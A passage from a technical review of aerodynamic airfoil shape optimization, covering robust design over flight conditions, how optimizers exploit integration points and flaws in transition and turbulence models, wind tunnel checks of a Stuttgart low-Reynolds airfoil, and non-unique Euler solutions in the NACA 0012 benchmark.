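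A recent optimization with a real flow code shows the same conflict between average and worst-case performance. In *Robust Airfoil Design Optimization via a Bilevel Model-Based Methodology*, Kurt, Bük and colleagues (2026) reshaped the RAE 2822 using 38 design variables and a RANS code. They maximized the lowest lift-to-drag ratio for Mach numbers from 0.715 to 0.735 and angles of attack from 2.82 to 3.02 degrees. Over 16 conditions in that range, the robust airfoil's ratio averaged 58.4 and never fell below 54.3. An airfoil optimized only for the middle of the range had a higher average, 62.0, but its ratio fell to 51.2 at the highest Mach number and angle of attack.

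The comparison is imperfect because some of the one-point searches ended too early. One of them reached a ratio of only 56.8 at its own design condition, where the robust airfoil reached 63.8. The robust search also used only seven flow solutions to find the worst condition for each shape. If it misses the true worst condition, the airfoil looks better than it is, so the optimizer tends to select shapes for which this happens. Kurt and colleagues leave the effect of these errors to future work.

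### Exploiting the integration points

A flow code cannot compute the drag at every Mach number, so in practice a sum replaces the integral for the expected drag. The Langley group mostly used four points, at Mach 0.70, 0.733, 0.767 and 0.80, and the trapezoid rule, which gives them weights of 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. The objective is then a fixed weighted sum again, and the optimizer can reduce it without reducing the integral.

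A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a change of shape alters the drag by

δ(M) = −a cos(2π(M − 0.70)/h),

where h is the distance between neighbouring points. At all four points the cosine equals 1, so the drag there falls by a. Halfway between them it rises by a, and over the whole range the rises and falls cancel. With a = 5, the trapezoid rule gives a gain of 5 counts, while the true average has not changed. The flow code may be exactly right at every Mach number. The error comes from the integration rule, and the optimizer shapes the drag curve to make that error as favourable as possible.

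Huyse and Lewis (2001), in *Aerodynamic shape optimization of two-dimensional airfoils under uncertain conditions*, proposed moving the points at every step of the optimization. If all the points in the example shift by s, the computed change becomes roughly −a cos(2πs/h), which is a gain for some shifts, a loss for others, and zero on average. Ripples in the drag curve therefore give no lasting improvement, but a change that lowers drag over the whole range is a gain wherever the points lie. Huyse and Lewis moved the points randomly and recalculated the weights each time, but they thought any scheme that kept moving the points would work.

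Moving the points makes the search take somewhat more computation, because the program has to find new angles of attack to keep the lift constant. It also makes progress harder to judge, since the computed average may be slightly too high in one step and slightly too low in the next.

Huyse also tried a second-moment method, which needs no integration points. If the Mach number has mean μ and standard deviation σ, a Taylor expansion gives

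E[C] ≈ C(D, μ) + ½σ² C″(D, μ),

where C″ is the second derivative of drag with respect to Mach number. A narrow trough at μ has a large second derivative and so a large penalty. If drag rises by 10 counts when the Mach number moves 0.01 away from the bottom of the trough, and σ is 0.02, the penalty is 40 counts. But the formula uses only the curve's behaviour at μ, so it becomes unreliable when a shock appears elsewhere in the range.

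Optimizing for the worst case does not solve the problem if the list of Mach numbers is fixed. Li and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, an airfoil that minimizes a weighted sum of drags also satisfies the optimality conditions of a worst-case problem at the same Mach numbers, with the drags suitably scaled. Worst-case optimization can therefore produce the same troughs.

### The profile optimization method

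Li and colleagues kept the points fixed and changed the way the optimizer moves from one shape to the next. They called a plot of drag against Mach number a profile, and their method tries to lower the whole profile at every iteration:

1. At each sampled Mach number, find the angle of attack that gives the required lift.
2. Compute the lift, the drag and their gradients at each of these conditions.
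3. Use the gradients to predict the effect of small changes, and find the change of shape that minimizes the largest ratio of predicted drag to current drag. The predicted lift must not fall below the required value, and no design variable may move further than a set limit.
4. Adjust that limit until the predicted reduction in drag equals a chosen rate, such as 5 percent.
5. If several changes achieve this, choose the smallest.
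6. Apply the change and start again. Stop when no small change lowers the drag at all the sampled Mach numbers, or when the drag at one of them has risen and the total reduction has become negligible.

Dividing each drag by its current value makes all of them fall by about the same percentage. With two Mach numbers, some change will lower both drags unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Minimizing an ordinary weighted sum doesn't require every drag to fall, so it can increase drag at one Mach number if that allows a larger reduction at another.

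The rate in step 4 also helps protect against numerical error. A very small predicted reduction could be an artefact of the code, and a very large one would take the shape beyond the region where the gradients are reliable. Li and colleagues suggest a rate of about 1 percent per iteration for a code with a drag error of 0.5 percent. Choosing the smallest change keeps the new airfoil close to the old one, on the assumption that the old one was reasonable.

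Li and colleagues say that adaptive weights let the profile method work with far fewer points than the m + 1 that their theorem requires for m design variables. Their experiments support this, but the theorem still applies if the method runs until no small change lowers all the sampled drags. At that point, some positive combination of the drag gradients is zero, which is the theorem's starting condition, so the design can still be improved at some other Mach number. The method's protection must therefore come from its small, balanced steps and early stopping.

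### Results on the NACA 0012

Li and colleagues compared the methods on the NACA 0012 problem, where optimizing at four fixed Mach numbers had produced four troughs in drag. Langley's FUN2D code solved the Euler equations on a grid of 3,060 points. The 20 design variables were the heights of spline control points, and the required lift coefficient was 0.4. The table gives the reductions in drag relative to the original airfoil at 24 Mach numbers between 0.7 and 0.8.

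| Method | Sampled Mach numbers | Smallest reduction | Largest reduction | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile method | 3 | 5.1% | 82.9% | 70.2% |
| Profile method | 4 | 1.4% | 82.7% | 69.7% |
| Profile method | 8 | 4.1% | 82.6% | 67.9% |
| Fixed weighted sum | 4 | 46.2% | 89.4% | 81.1% |
| Expected drag, moving points | 4 | 49.6% | 89.4% | 82.6% |

As intended, the moving points removed the troughs that the fixed weighted sum had produced. They also gave slightly lower drag on average.

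The profile method gave smooth airfoils and smooth drag curves at every stage, and the number of sampled points made little difference to the final shape. But it reduced drag the least in this test. Even the airfoil from the fixed weighted sum, whose drag curve had troughs, had less drag across the range. Li and colleagues explain that the profile method uses only local gradients, and that no small step from its final airfoil toward the better ones lowered drag at every sampled point. The poor starting airfoil probably exaggerates the difference, because the best shapes lie far from it.

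At a lift coefficient of 0.2, the NACA 0012 was already close to optimal at the lower speeds, so the method could not lower the drag at every speed. It raised the drag slightly around Mach 0.73, where the original airfoil had its minimum, and moved the minimum to about Mach 0.78.

Padula and Li then put the competing methods into one program, which removed differences due to the optimizer. Two settings controlled each run: the desired reduction in average drag per iteration and the reduction required at each Mach number. The program behaved much like the profile method when the settings were equal, and it minimized an ordinary weighted sum when the second requirement was switched off. It always kept the adjustable step size and the preference for the smallest change.

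Every setting produced a smooth airfoil with less drag over the whole range. Fixed and randomly moving points gave nearly the same drag curves after 30 iterations. A weighted sum at four fixed points did about as well after 50 iterations as one at 21 points, although the theorem requires at least 21 points for 20 variables. Padula and Li concluded that the direction and size of the steps mattered most. These runs stopped after a fixed number of iterations, so they do not show whether troughs would have appeared later, as they had in the earlier study.

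They give the final expected drag as a coefficient between 0.0003 and 0.0004, which seems to be the area under the drag curve. Dividing by the width of the Mach range, 0.1, gives an average of 30 to 40 counts.

The group later tested the profile method with a viscous version of FUN2D. *Aerospace Applications of Optimization under Uncertainty*, by Padula, Gumbert and Li, describes a run that started from the RAE 2822. It used 35 spline control points and the same lift coefficient and four Mach numbers as Drela's final run on that airfoil. After ten iterations the drag was lower both at the sampled Mach numbers and between them. The reduction was largest at the highest speed and modest below Mach 0.73. Li and Padula also tried the method on airfoils from experienced design teams, and *Robust Airfoil Optimization in High Resolution Design Space* (2003) reports results at least as good as those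 of traditional design. Improving these airfoils is a stronger test than improving the NACA 0012 at transonic speeds.

In these viscous runs, noise in the computed gradients also caused random changes to the surface. Once a bump had formed, the optimizer could not remove it and tended to make the surface wavier in later iterations. Li and Padula (2004), in *Using High Resolution Design Spaces for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Under Uncertainty*, explain that irregular shape changes make the linear predictions of drag inaccurate, which can cause the search to fail. Padula and colleagues wanted to add explicit smoothing before offering the method to industry.

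### Errors that occur at every Mach number

All of these methods assume that the code computes the drag correctly at each condition. Suppose instead that

computed drag = C(D, M) + e(D),

where the error e depends on the shape but not on the Mach number. The computed average is then the true average plus e(D), and the computed worst case is the true worst case plus e(D). The variance does not change at all. If the code understates the drag of some shape by 15 counts at every speed, each of these objectives gives that shape the full 15 counts as a reward. Sampling more Mach numbers makes no difference. Robust optimization over flight conditions therefore cannot correct an error that the code makes at every condition. It helps only with errors that vary from one condition to another and partly cancel.

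The NACA 0012 tests had an error of this kind, since an Euler code leaves out the boundary layer at every Mach number. Li and colleagues acknowledged that this might make their airfoils somewhat unrealistic. The optimizer made the front of the airfoil thinner and the rear thicker, which moved the shock back. A thicker rear can make the pressure rise more steeply towards the trailing edge, which an inviscid code does not penalize. But the shape is not necessarily an artefact, because earlier researchers obtained a similar one with a viscous code and only three design variables.

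Viscous codes also give different values for drag. For the RAE 2822 at a lift coefficient of 0.743, Kurt and colleagues list a measured drag of 127 counts and 131 from their own code. Three other published computations, two at a slightly higher Mach number, gave 112, 122 and 150. The spread is as large as many of the drag reductions that optimizers find.

### Treating the turbulence model as uncertain

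A designer can use the same mathematics to average over several models in the analysis code as well as several flight conditions. Jofre and Doostan did this for the NACA 0012 at low speed in *Rapid Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Under Parametric and Turbulence Model Uncertainty* (2021). They let the Reynolds number vary from 1 million to 10 million and chose at random among five RANS turbulence models, each with equal probability. The design variables were the angle of attack and the heights of 40 control points around the airfoil.

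At each step, the program drew four new combinations of Reynolds number and turbulence model, computed the drag and its gradient for each, and moved the shape in the direction that improved the estimated objective. Like the moving Mach numbers of Huyse and Lewis, this keeps the optimizer from adapting the shape to a fixed sample. Two combinations per step made the search unstable, and eight doubled the computation for little benefit. With four, the optimization took about four times as much computation as an ordinary one-point run.

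Jofre and Doostan then computed the drag of each finished airfoil for the same 100 random combinations:

| Objective | Average drag (counts) | Standard deviation (counts) |
|---|---|---|
| One Reynolds number, one turbulence model | 180 | 45 |
| Average drag | 110 | 44 |
| Mean plus variance, λ = 10 | 120 | 20 |
| Mean plus variance, λ = 100 | 130 | 10 |

The one-point airfoil had 96 counts of drag at the Reynolds number and with the turbulence model used to optimize it, but its drag nearly doubled on average when both varied. Its leading edge was thin, much like the sharp leading edges on the one-point wing of Lyu and colleagues. Airfoils optimized with a larger λ had blunter leading edges. Because the Reynolds number and the turbulence model varied together, the results do not show how much of the increase in drag came from the model.

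The last run, with λ = 100, probably stopped before reaching its optimum. When the formula uses drag coefficients and λ = 100, the airfoil from that run scores about 131 counts, which is worse than the score of about 124 for the airfoil from the λ = 10 run. The average drag figures are rounded, so the true difference could be smaller.

Averaging over the five models prevents the optimizer from exploiting a peculiarity of one of them, but errors from assumptions they share remain in the average. All five, for example, represent the effect of eddies as an extra viscosity. The equal probabilities are also a convention, since nobody knows how likely each model is to be right for a shape that has never flown. Jofre and Doostan evaluated the airfoils with the same five models they had used to design them, so the results don't show how the airfoils would perform in a wind tunnel.

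Another method tests the shared assumption directly. A turbulence model supplies the Reynolds stresses, which describe how eddies carry momentum across the flow. At each point these stresses form an ellipsoid. *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022) describes how engineers push the ellipsoid towards its extreme shapes, in which the eddies move air in only one direction, in two, or equally in all three. They combine each shape with two orientations. The third shape is a sphere, which is the same in both orientations, so there are five cases instead of six. Five extra RANS solutions, which can run at the same time as the normal one, then give a range for the drag.

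Mishra, Mukhopadhaya and colleagues (2018), in *An uncertainty estimation module for turbulence model predictions in SU2*, built this method into the open-source code SU2. In their test cases, the ranges covered a significant part of the difference between RANS results and more accurate data. They did not cover all of it, so the true drag may still exceed the top of the range, even if a designer minimizes that value. The method also requires six times as many flow solutions for each shape and operating point.

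### Treating transition as uncertain

The critical N of the e^N method is the obvious quantity to vary for laminar-flow airfoils, because it depends on air disturbances that the designer cannot know beforehand. Rashad's thesis, *High-Fidelity Aerodynamic Shape Optimization for Natural Laminar Flow*, combines a RANS code with Drela's envelope version of the method and develops a way to optimize airfoils for a range of critical N values. Sabater, Bekemeyer and Görtz (2022), whose set-up Kurt and colleagues summarize, also included the crossflow instability of swept wings, with its own critical N, and in some runs varied the Mach number and lift too. They minimized either the average drag or its 95 percent quantile, the level that drag exceeds in only 5 percent of cases. The quantile is less extreme than the worst case and, unlike the variance, does not penalize low drag.

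Drela's calculations for the DAI 1335 showed that no single value of N is pessimistic at every lift coefficient, so designing for one value, though simpler, is not enough. But varying the critical N changes only the threshold at which the code predicts transition, not how it computes the growth of the waves. If the code gets that growth wrong for an unusual airfoil, the error is present at every threshold.

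## A Stuttgart airfoil shaped by a simplified transition model

Lutz and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart used optimization partly to look for mistakes in the transition model itself, not only in its critical N. They optimized airfoils for low Reynolds numbers, where transition usually happens in a separation bubble and is hard to predict. They then tested a version of one airfoil in a wind tunnel. They hoped the optimizer would find unconventional shapes that could give designers new ideas, and the test would expose weak points in their aerodynamic model.

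### A model fast enough for a wide search

Gradient methods tend to stop at a nearby local minimum, and Lutz and colleagues observed that most optimized airfoils published until then looked much like their starting airfoils. To find completely new shapes, they chose POINTER, a commercial optimizer that combines a genetic algorithm with two local search methods, and gave it many design variables.

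Such a search analyses a very large number of airfoils, so each analysis had to be quick. The team extended an older program by the airfoil designer Richard Eppler. At each angle of attack, the extended program does the following:

1. A panel method computes the inviscid flow, which gives the air speed along the surface.
2. An integral method follows the laminar boundary layer downstream. It tracks the layer's overall thicknesses, not the speed at every height above the surface.
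3. The e^N method predicts transition. It looks up the growth rates of waves of different frequencies in a database, which also covers separated layers.
4. If the laminar layer separates before transition, a simplified bubble model estimates how much thicker the layer is when it reattaches.
5. A second integral method follows the turbulent layer to the trailing edge, where a formula converts its thickness into drag.

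The boundary layer has no effect on the outer flow in this calculation, unlike in XFOIL. Eppler's program can repeat the calculation with a corrected outer flow, but Lutz and colleagues switched this off. One analysis then took roughly a hundredth as much computation as an XFOIL run, and the computed drag varied more smoothly from one shape to the next, which made the search easier.

Each design variable was the angle of attack at which the air speed stays constant along one segment of the surface. On the upper surface, air slows down along the segment at higher angles and speeds up at lower ones. The optimizer could therefore control the pressure changes that determine whether the boundary layer separates, and the program then computed the shape that produces them. These variables make it easy to create a local dip in speed, which takes only one segment where the air slows down followed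 by one where it speeds up.

### How the model computes bubble drag

The bubble model assumes that the outer speed stays at its value at separation, u_S, until transition. The separated layer leaves the wall at an angle taken from experiments, so its displacement thickness δ* grows in proportion to distance, while its momentum thickness stays at θ_S. At the transition point, the model reattaches the layer immediately and lowers the outer speed to the inviscid value there, u_R.

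With no friction and a constant δ* during this drop, the momentum equation used earlier for the Daedalus airfoil can be integrated exactly:

u_R²θ_R = u_S²θ_S + ½δ*(u_S² − u_R²).

Dividing by u_R²θ_S gives the growth of the momentum thickness over the whole bubble,

θ_R/θ_S = r² + ½H(r² − 1),

where r = u_S/u_R and H = δ*/θ_S at transition. If H is 10 and r is 1.1, the momentum thickness grows by a factor of 2.26. If the bubble is longer, so that H is 20, the factor is 3.31. If the speed is the same at both ends, r is 1 and the momentum thickness does not grow at all, whatever the value of H.

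This formula needs no iteration and avoids the hardest part of the problem, the unsteady, recirculating air inside the bubble, for which Lutz and colleagues considered the available laws uncertain. But it does not include the speeds between the two ends, which can affect the result only by changing where separation and transition occur. In a real bubble, the trapped air, the layer above it and the outer flow affect one another along the entire length.

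### Calibrating the critical N

Lutz and colleagues considered it unreliable to estimate a wind tunnel's critical N from the measured turbulence level. That level includes fluctuations over a wide range of frequencies, while the waves that cause transition grow only in a narrow band. In a quiet tunnel, fluctuations in that band are about as weak as the electronic noise of the measuring instrument. Sound and turbulence that contribute equally to the measured level can also start waves of very different strengths.

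The usual alternative is to measure where transition occurs on a known airfoil and find the value of N that the code computes there. This calibrates the tunnel and the code together, which fits van Ingen's advice to recalibrate after changing any component. It is harder at low Reynolds numbers because a separation bubble usually interferes. Lutz and colleagues therefore designed a symmetric airfoil on which, at zero angle of attack, the boundary layer becomes turbulent without separating. They could set this angle very accurately by comparing the pressures on the two sides.

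They then moved a miniature pressure tube along the surface at Reynolds numbers of 200,000 and 250,000. The wall friction starts to rise at the onset of transition and peaks at its end, so the calibrated N depends on which point the engineer chooses. Lutz and colleagues chose the onset, where the code switches to its turbulent equations, and rounded the computed value to 12. At N = 12, the strongest wave has grown by a factor of about 163,000, about 20 times as much as at the usual value of 9.

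They calibrated with inviscid air speeds to match the optimization. Including the effect of the boundary layer lowered the values of N only slightly, because this effect is very small on a symmetric airfoil at zero angle of attack. It can be much larger on an airfoil that produces lift or has a large bubble. The calibration was careful, but it set only one number, using an attached boundary layer, and did not test the bubble model on which the optimized airfoils would depend.

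### The valley in the velocity distribution

The Stuttgart optimizer minimized the sum of the drag coefficients at several angles of attack, with no constraints on the shape or the pitching moment. In 1974, an optimizer without constraints had removed almost all of the computed drag by thinning the airfoil. Using several angles prevented this at Stuttgart, because a very thin airfoil has low drag over only a narrow range of angles. The resulting airfoils were still thin, with a thickness of 6.34 percent of the chord for the lowest of the three design Reynolds numbers, 7.43 percent for 300,000 and 7.77 percent for the highest.

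The airfoil for a Reynolds number of 300,000 was named TL 133-O. The model predicted laminar flow on its lower surface all the way to the trailing edge. On the upper surface, the air slowed sharply, at an almost constant rate, towards the trailing edge. Just ahead of this slowdown, the computed speed fell and then rose again.

The front of the valley made the laminar layer separate. The layer became turbulent and reattached at the end of the valley, just before the long slowdown. Transition there is ideal for low drag, because the layer stays laminar for as long as possible but is turbulent before the pressure rises steeply. According to the model, the turbulent layer then reached the trailing edge without separating.

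The optimizer could also have destabilized an attached boundary layer gradually, with a long stretch of gently rising pressure. Lutz and colleagues gave two possible reasons why it produced a bubble instead: the limited range of design angles, and the bubble model, in which the air speeds inside the valley do not directly affect the drag.

The formula for θ_R/θ_S shows how large this advantage could be. On a smooth airfoil, a bubble that reattaches further down a pressure rise ends at a lower speed, so r is greater than 1 and the momentum thickness grows. Behind a valley, the inviscid speed has risen again by the time the layer reattaches. If the speed has returned to its value at separation, the model computes no growth in momentum thickness and no drag from the bubble itself. The optimizer can then use a bubble to cause transition with almost no added drag.

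The missing feedback may have made the valley look even better. A separated layer changes the outline that the outer flow follows, so a real bubble would probably fill part of the valley and change the flow speeds that caused it. On the Daedalus airfoil, by contrast, the optimizer placed bumps under bubbles using a code that includes this feedback.

The valley may not be a flaw. Designers deliberately trigger transition with strips of tape, and a small dip in speed might do the same without tape. But the model was least reliable where the optimizer had made its most unusual change, so this part of the airfoil needed experimental testing.

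### The wind tunnel test

Lutz and colleagues postponed testing the valley to a later experiment. They smoothed it out of the velocity distribution and computed a new airfoil shape to match. To replace the bubble, they fitted a turbulator, a trip made of tape with small bumps, at 77 percent of the chord on the upper surface. They tested this version at a Reynolds number of 300,000 and compared it with the RG 15, a hand-designed airfoil that had been very successful on model gliders.

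| Airfoil | Thickness | How the upper surface layer becomes turbulent | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL 133-O | 7.43% | Bubble in the valley (predicted) | No |
| TL 133-O-smooth | 7.56% | Turbulator at 77% of chord | Yes |
| RG 15 | 8.93% | Long, shallow bubble | Yes |

A force balance measured the lift. A row of probes measured the pressure lost in the wake to determine the drag, and moved along the span to average out variations.

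The measured drag of the smoothed airfoil agreed reasonably well with the prediction, and its low-drag range matched the design range. But its average drag over that range was almost the same as the RG 15's. The RG 15 had lower minimum drag, while the smoothed airfoil had somewhat lower drag near the upper end of the range. Lutz and colleagues called the result "somewhat disappointing" because the RG 15 had not been designed for these conditions.

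For the comparison, the team had set the program to start turbulent flow at the turbulator, so neither the critical N nor the bubble model determined the result on the upper surface. The test mainly checked the calculation of the turbulent boundary layer and the drag formula, so the good agreement does not validate the transition model. The test also could not show whether the valley would have worked, because the tested airfoil no longer had one.

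The disappointing average has several possible causes. Lutz and colleagues first suspected weak points in the aerodynamic model, but they also pointed to their own modification, which had raised the predicted minimum drag above that of the original TL 133-O. The turbulator may also have contributed. The three tripped airfoils of Gopalarathnam and colleagues had no clear advantage over untripped ones, and the group notes that designers had mostly relied on trial and error because the effects of trips are hard to predict.

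Another possible explanation is that the model overstated the drag of airfoils like the RG 15. In its low-drag range, the RG 15 has long, shallow bubbles on both surfaces, and the boundary layer on the lower surface stays laminar to the trailing edge. Lutz and colleagues thought this arrangement might be better than a sharply located transition followed by a steep pressure rise. But they had built their model for short bubbles, and its drag formula at the trailing edge is also doubtful when a bubble extends almost into the wake. If the model did overstate the drag of such airfoils, the optimizer would have rejected them even though the model's prediction for the chosen airfoil was roughly right. The team could identify this possible error only because they tested a competing airfoil in the wind tunnel as well as the chosen one.

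Two further comparisons could separate these causes. Running the RG 15 through the same model would show whether its predicted drag is too high. Testing the original TL 133-O with its valley would show whether the bubble adds as little drag as predicted. Lutz and colleagues also recommended repeating the optimization, perhaps with fewer design variables, using a code such as XFOIL, which includes the feedback.

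### A bubble near the leading edge

In another experiment from the same paper, Lutz and colleagues used the bubble model to explore whether a bubble near the leading edge could replace a fixed turbulator. A fixed turbulator has to sit far forward to work at high lift, but in that position it causes transition too early at low lift. At high angles of attack, air speeds up strongly around a sharper nose and then slows abruptly, which would create a bubble only when the airfoil needs one. The boundary layer is very thin near the leading edge, so θ_S is small and the model predicts little extra drag.

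They tested the idea on the NACA 0009, a symmetric airfoil 9 percent thick, and on two versions with smaller nose radii, at a lower Reynolds number than in the RG 15 comparison. At higher angles, the sharpest version did have the shortest bubble. But the flow separated from it at a higher speed, so the pressure rise at reattachment was larger, which increased the momentum thickness. In the formula, H was smaller but r was larger.

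The three airfoils had very similar drag, though the one with the intermediate nose radius had slightly less over part of the lift range. Lutz and colleagues concluded that changing the nose radius alone had not produced the behaviour they wanted. Viscous effects had largely removed the differences between the airfoils that appeared in the inviscid calculation.

This is indirect evidence about the valley, which existed only in an inviscid velocity distribution. If viscous effects can even out large changes near the nose, they may also flatten a valley further back. But these effects are stronger at lower Reynolds numbers, so they might flatten the valley less at 300,000.

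### Later optimized laminar airfoils

*Airfoil Design Using a Genetic Algorithm and an Inverse Method* (Gardner and Selig, 2003) optimized airfoils at the same Reynolds number with XFOIL, which includes the feedback the Stuttgart model lacked. Its design variables also controlled the velocity distribution through Eppler's method. On a simpler test problem, five such variables gave better results than ten that moved the surface directly, provided an experienced designer chose the segments. Gradient methods failed because the drag computed by XFOIL was jagged and the code did not converge for some shapes.

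They then tried to improve on the SG6042, a hand-designed airfoil that was among the best available for these conditions. At a lift coefficient of 0.92, XFOIL predicted a lift-to-drag ratio of 104 for the SG6042 and 105 for the optimized airfoil. The difference is about one drag count, less than XFOIL can reliably predict. The optimized airfoil was also worse at other lift coefficients, as they expected from a search at a single operating point. They did not test it in a wind tunnel. As at Stuttgart, the optimizer at best roughly matched a good designer at a Reynolds number of 300,000, although this time the analysis did not use the simplified bubble model.

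Sailplanes fly at somewhat higher Reynolds numbers. In *Aerodynamic Design of a Morphing Wing Sailplane*, Achleitner, Rohde-Brandenburger and colleagues (2020) optimized an airfoil whose front section bends downwards for slow flight. They minimized a sum of drag at four lift coefficients, weighted using flight data. Each weight is the share of the aircraft's drag that comes from the airfoils, multiplied by a measure of how often sailplanes fly at that lift coefficient. At a lift coefficient of 0.3, the weight is 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.17, and at 0.9 it is 0.38 × 0.2, or about 0.08.

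The optimized airfoil's pressure distribution was somewhat wavy, and the airfoil lost lift abruptly beyond its low-drag range. The team corrected both problems by hand, which also widened the low-drag range. But the changes enlarged a bubble on the lower surface and raised the computed drag at lift coefficients between 1.3 and 1.7. The team accepted the extra drag and checked the stall with a RANS code before committing to an expensive wind tunnel test. As with the Stuttgart airfoil, a test of the reworked shape cannot confirm the optimizer's result, because the shape also includes the engineers' changes.

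*Aerodynamic Design and Performance Analysis of a Morphing Wing Racing Sailplane* (Achleitner, 2025) explains another difficulty, caused by the waves in the boundary layer. On the upper surface of Achleitner's optimized airfoils, the pressure distribution has a dip at the end of the bending section, so the air slows down, speeds up again and then slows for good. The waves grow where the air slows, because the velocity profile there has an inflection point, which makes it unstable to a wide range of frequencies. Where the air speeds up, the profile is mostly stable and the waves shrink.

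XFOIL's envelope method cannot represent this shrinking, because its growth rate is never negative. Suppose the strongest wave reaches n = 6 in the first slowdown, falls to 3 where the air speeds up, and then gains 4. Its true value is 7, but the envelope method gives 10 and predicts transition too early if the critical N is 9. This error makes the airfoil look worse than it is, so an optimizer using the method would tend to avoid such dips even if they were beneficial.

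Achleitner therefore added a version of XFOIL that follows the separate frequencies. It interpolates between growth rates stored for 15 types of velocity profile. When he checked both methods against wind tunnel measurements, this version predicted transition more accurately within the low-drag range, but the envelope method was better at the lower end of that range. He kept both and used the envelope method for some operating points. For some profiles, the point at which waves begin to grow differs slightly between the two methods. In theory it should be the same, and he does not know why it isn't.

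The measurements he used came from existing airfoils, among them the DU89-134-14, which is used on several production sailplanes. These measurements support the fuller method in general but do not directly test the damping in the dips of the new airfoils. An optimizer can use that damping to delay transition in the computation. If the waves shrink less in real air, transition will come earlier and drag will be higher than predicted.

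Achleitner also added a constraint against sudden flow separation at the leading edge, which neither version of XFOIL can detect. This separation can occur when the nose is too thin, and it can make the aircraft hard to handle. He required the upper surface to have a height of at least 1.8 percent of the chord at 1.25 percent of the chord behind the leading edge. The limit is based on a correlation from wind turbine airfoils and, like the rear pressure limit of 1974, makes up for physics missing from the analysis.

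Engineers can separate transition errors from other errors by testing the same airfoil with natural and with fixed transition. If a code predicts the drag correctly only when transition is fixed, the transition model is the likely source of the error. *ECN-G1-21 Airfoil* describes a family of wind turbine airfoils optimized with RFOIL, a descendant of XFOIL. The designers tested the 21 percent thick member both ways at several Reynolds numbers. The Stuttgart team had a prediction and a measurement only for fixed transition.

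*Aerodynamic Design and Experimental Characterization of an Airfoil at Low Reynolds Numbers* (2026) describes an airfoil optimized with a more complete flow model, unsteady RANS, which follows the changing flow over time. The Reynolds number was also much lower, at 50,000. Water tunnel experiments supported the computations, and the new airfoil had about 60 percent less drag than one named DEA-11 at the same lift. DEA-11 is probably the Daedalus airfoil, DAE-11, which Drela designed for a Reynolds number above 300,000. If so, much of the improvement may be due to DAE-11 operating far below its design Reynolds number.

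## The NACA 0012 benchmark: drag that depended on the grid and on the history of the run

The Stuttgart airfoils depended on an uncertain model of transition. A 2013 benchmark leaves out transition, friction and the boundary layer, so everyone who attempts it solves the same well-defined equations. Even so, for one airfoil optimized for the benchmark, some codes gave about 40 drag counts and another gave about 90.

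The benchmark is the first in a series from the AIAA Aerodynamic Design Optimization Discussion Group, which the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics launched so that researchers could try their optimizers on common problems. It asks for the airfoil with the lowest pressure drag at Mach 0.85 and zero angle of attack. Nowhere along the chord may the airfoil be thinner than the NACA 0012, whose upper surface is

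y = 0.6 (0.2969√x − 0.1260x − 0.3516x² + 0.2843x³ − 0.1036x⁴),

where x and y are fractions of the chord. The organizers adjusted the last coefficient slightly so that the trailing edge closes to a point.

The analysis code solves the Euler equations. A symmetric airfoil at zero angle of attack normally has no lift, so all the drag in the exact solution is wave drag. Hicks and colleagues worked on similar problems in 1974, but here the thickness rule prevents the optimizer from thinning the airfoil.

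### Shapes for air without a boundary layer

Six teams submitted seven airfoils. All seven had a blunt nose, a flat top, a strongly curved rear and a wide angle at the trailing edge.

The flat top weakens the shock because supersonic air hardly accelerates over a flat surface. The NACA 0012 curves away from the flow along most of its length, so the supersonic air keeps speeding up until it meets a strong shock. Since the optimizer could add thickness but not remove it, it had to flatten the top by building up the airfoil ahead of and behind its thickest point. This made the nose blunt and left only a short distance at the rear for the two surfaces to meet.

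In an inviscid model, a flow without shocks has no drag, however blunt the nose or steep the tail. In real air, the boundary layer would probably separate on the tail.

The NASA and Stanford team that designed airfoil 6 expected this. *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Benchmarks with Error Control and Automatic Parameterization* (Anderson, Nemec and Aftosmis, 2015) says that the shape would perform poorly in viscous flow and away from its design condition, but the team did not compute its viscous drag. Each time they increased the number of design variables, from 7 to 15 and then to 31, the nose became blunter, limited only by the distance from the leading edge to the first variable. The computed drag fell from 471 counts to 274, 133 and finally 41.

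These airfoils were produced for a test problem, and nobody proposed to fly them. They are still a clear case of an optimizer exploiting physics that the Euler equations leave out, because even an exact solution of those equations would favour the same features.

### One airfoil with two drag values

ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, offered to compute the drag of all seven airfoils in the same way. In *An Example of a Pitfall in Aerodynamic Shape Optimization* (2018), Destarac, Carrier and colleagues write that they planned to analyse each airfoil with ONERA's code, elsA, on grids with 256, 512 and 1,024 cells in each direction, then extrapolate to an infinitely fine grid. They expected the work to be "straightforward and dull".

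Airfoil 1 had less drag on each finer grid, as expected. For Airfoil 2, from McGill University, the drag rose as the grid became finer, to about 90 counts, and the code failed to converge fully on the medium grid. The designers had checked this airfoil with several codes and had always found about 40 counts.

The pressures showed that elsA had computed two different kinds of flow. On the coarsest grid, each side of the airfoil had one pocket of supersonic air. Away from the surface, a single shock ended the pocket. Near the surface, this shock split in two. The air slowed down at the first shock but stayed supersonic, briefly sped up again, and became subsonic at the second shock.

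On the finer grids, each side had two supersonic pockets. The first ended in a shock that slowed the air to subsonic speed. The air then sped up past the speed of sound again, and another shock ended the second pocket. This flow has much more wave drag.

One possible explanation was that the airfoil has two valid solutions at the same Mach number. Salas, Jameson and Melnik (1985), in *A Comparative Study of the Nonuniqueness Problem of the Potential Equation*, had presented evidence that such non-uniqueness was inherent in the simpler potential flow problem. In 1991 Jameson found airfoils with two numerical solutions of the Euler equations, and he warned in the same paper that optimization does not necessarily produce a good design.

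### Drag that depends on the direction of approach

A flow code starts from a guess and refines it until the flow stops changing. If two steady flows exist, the starting guess can determine which one the code finds. Destarac and colleagues tested for this with Mach number sweeps. They began at Mach 0.8505, where every airfoil had one pocket on each side, and lowered the Mach number in steps of 0.0001, starting each computation from the previous result.

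In a sweep on the coarsest grid, the flow over six of the seven airfoils jumped to two pockets just below Mach 0.85, and drag rose abruptly. On the finest grid, Destarac and colleagues lowered and then raised the Mach number for three of the airfoils. Airfoils 2 and 7 returned to the low-drag flow at a higher Mach number than the one at which they had left it. This dependence on the direction of the sweep is called hysteresis. Both flows are possible between the two jumps, a range that includes the design Mach number of 0.85.

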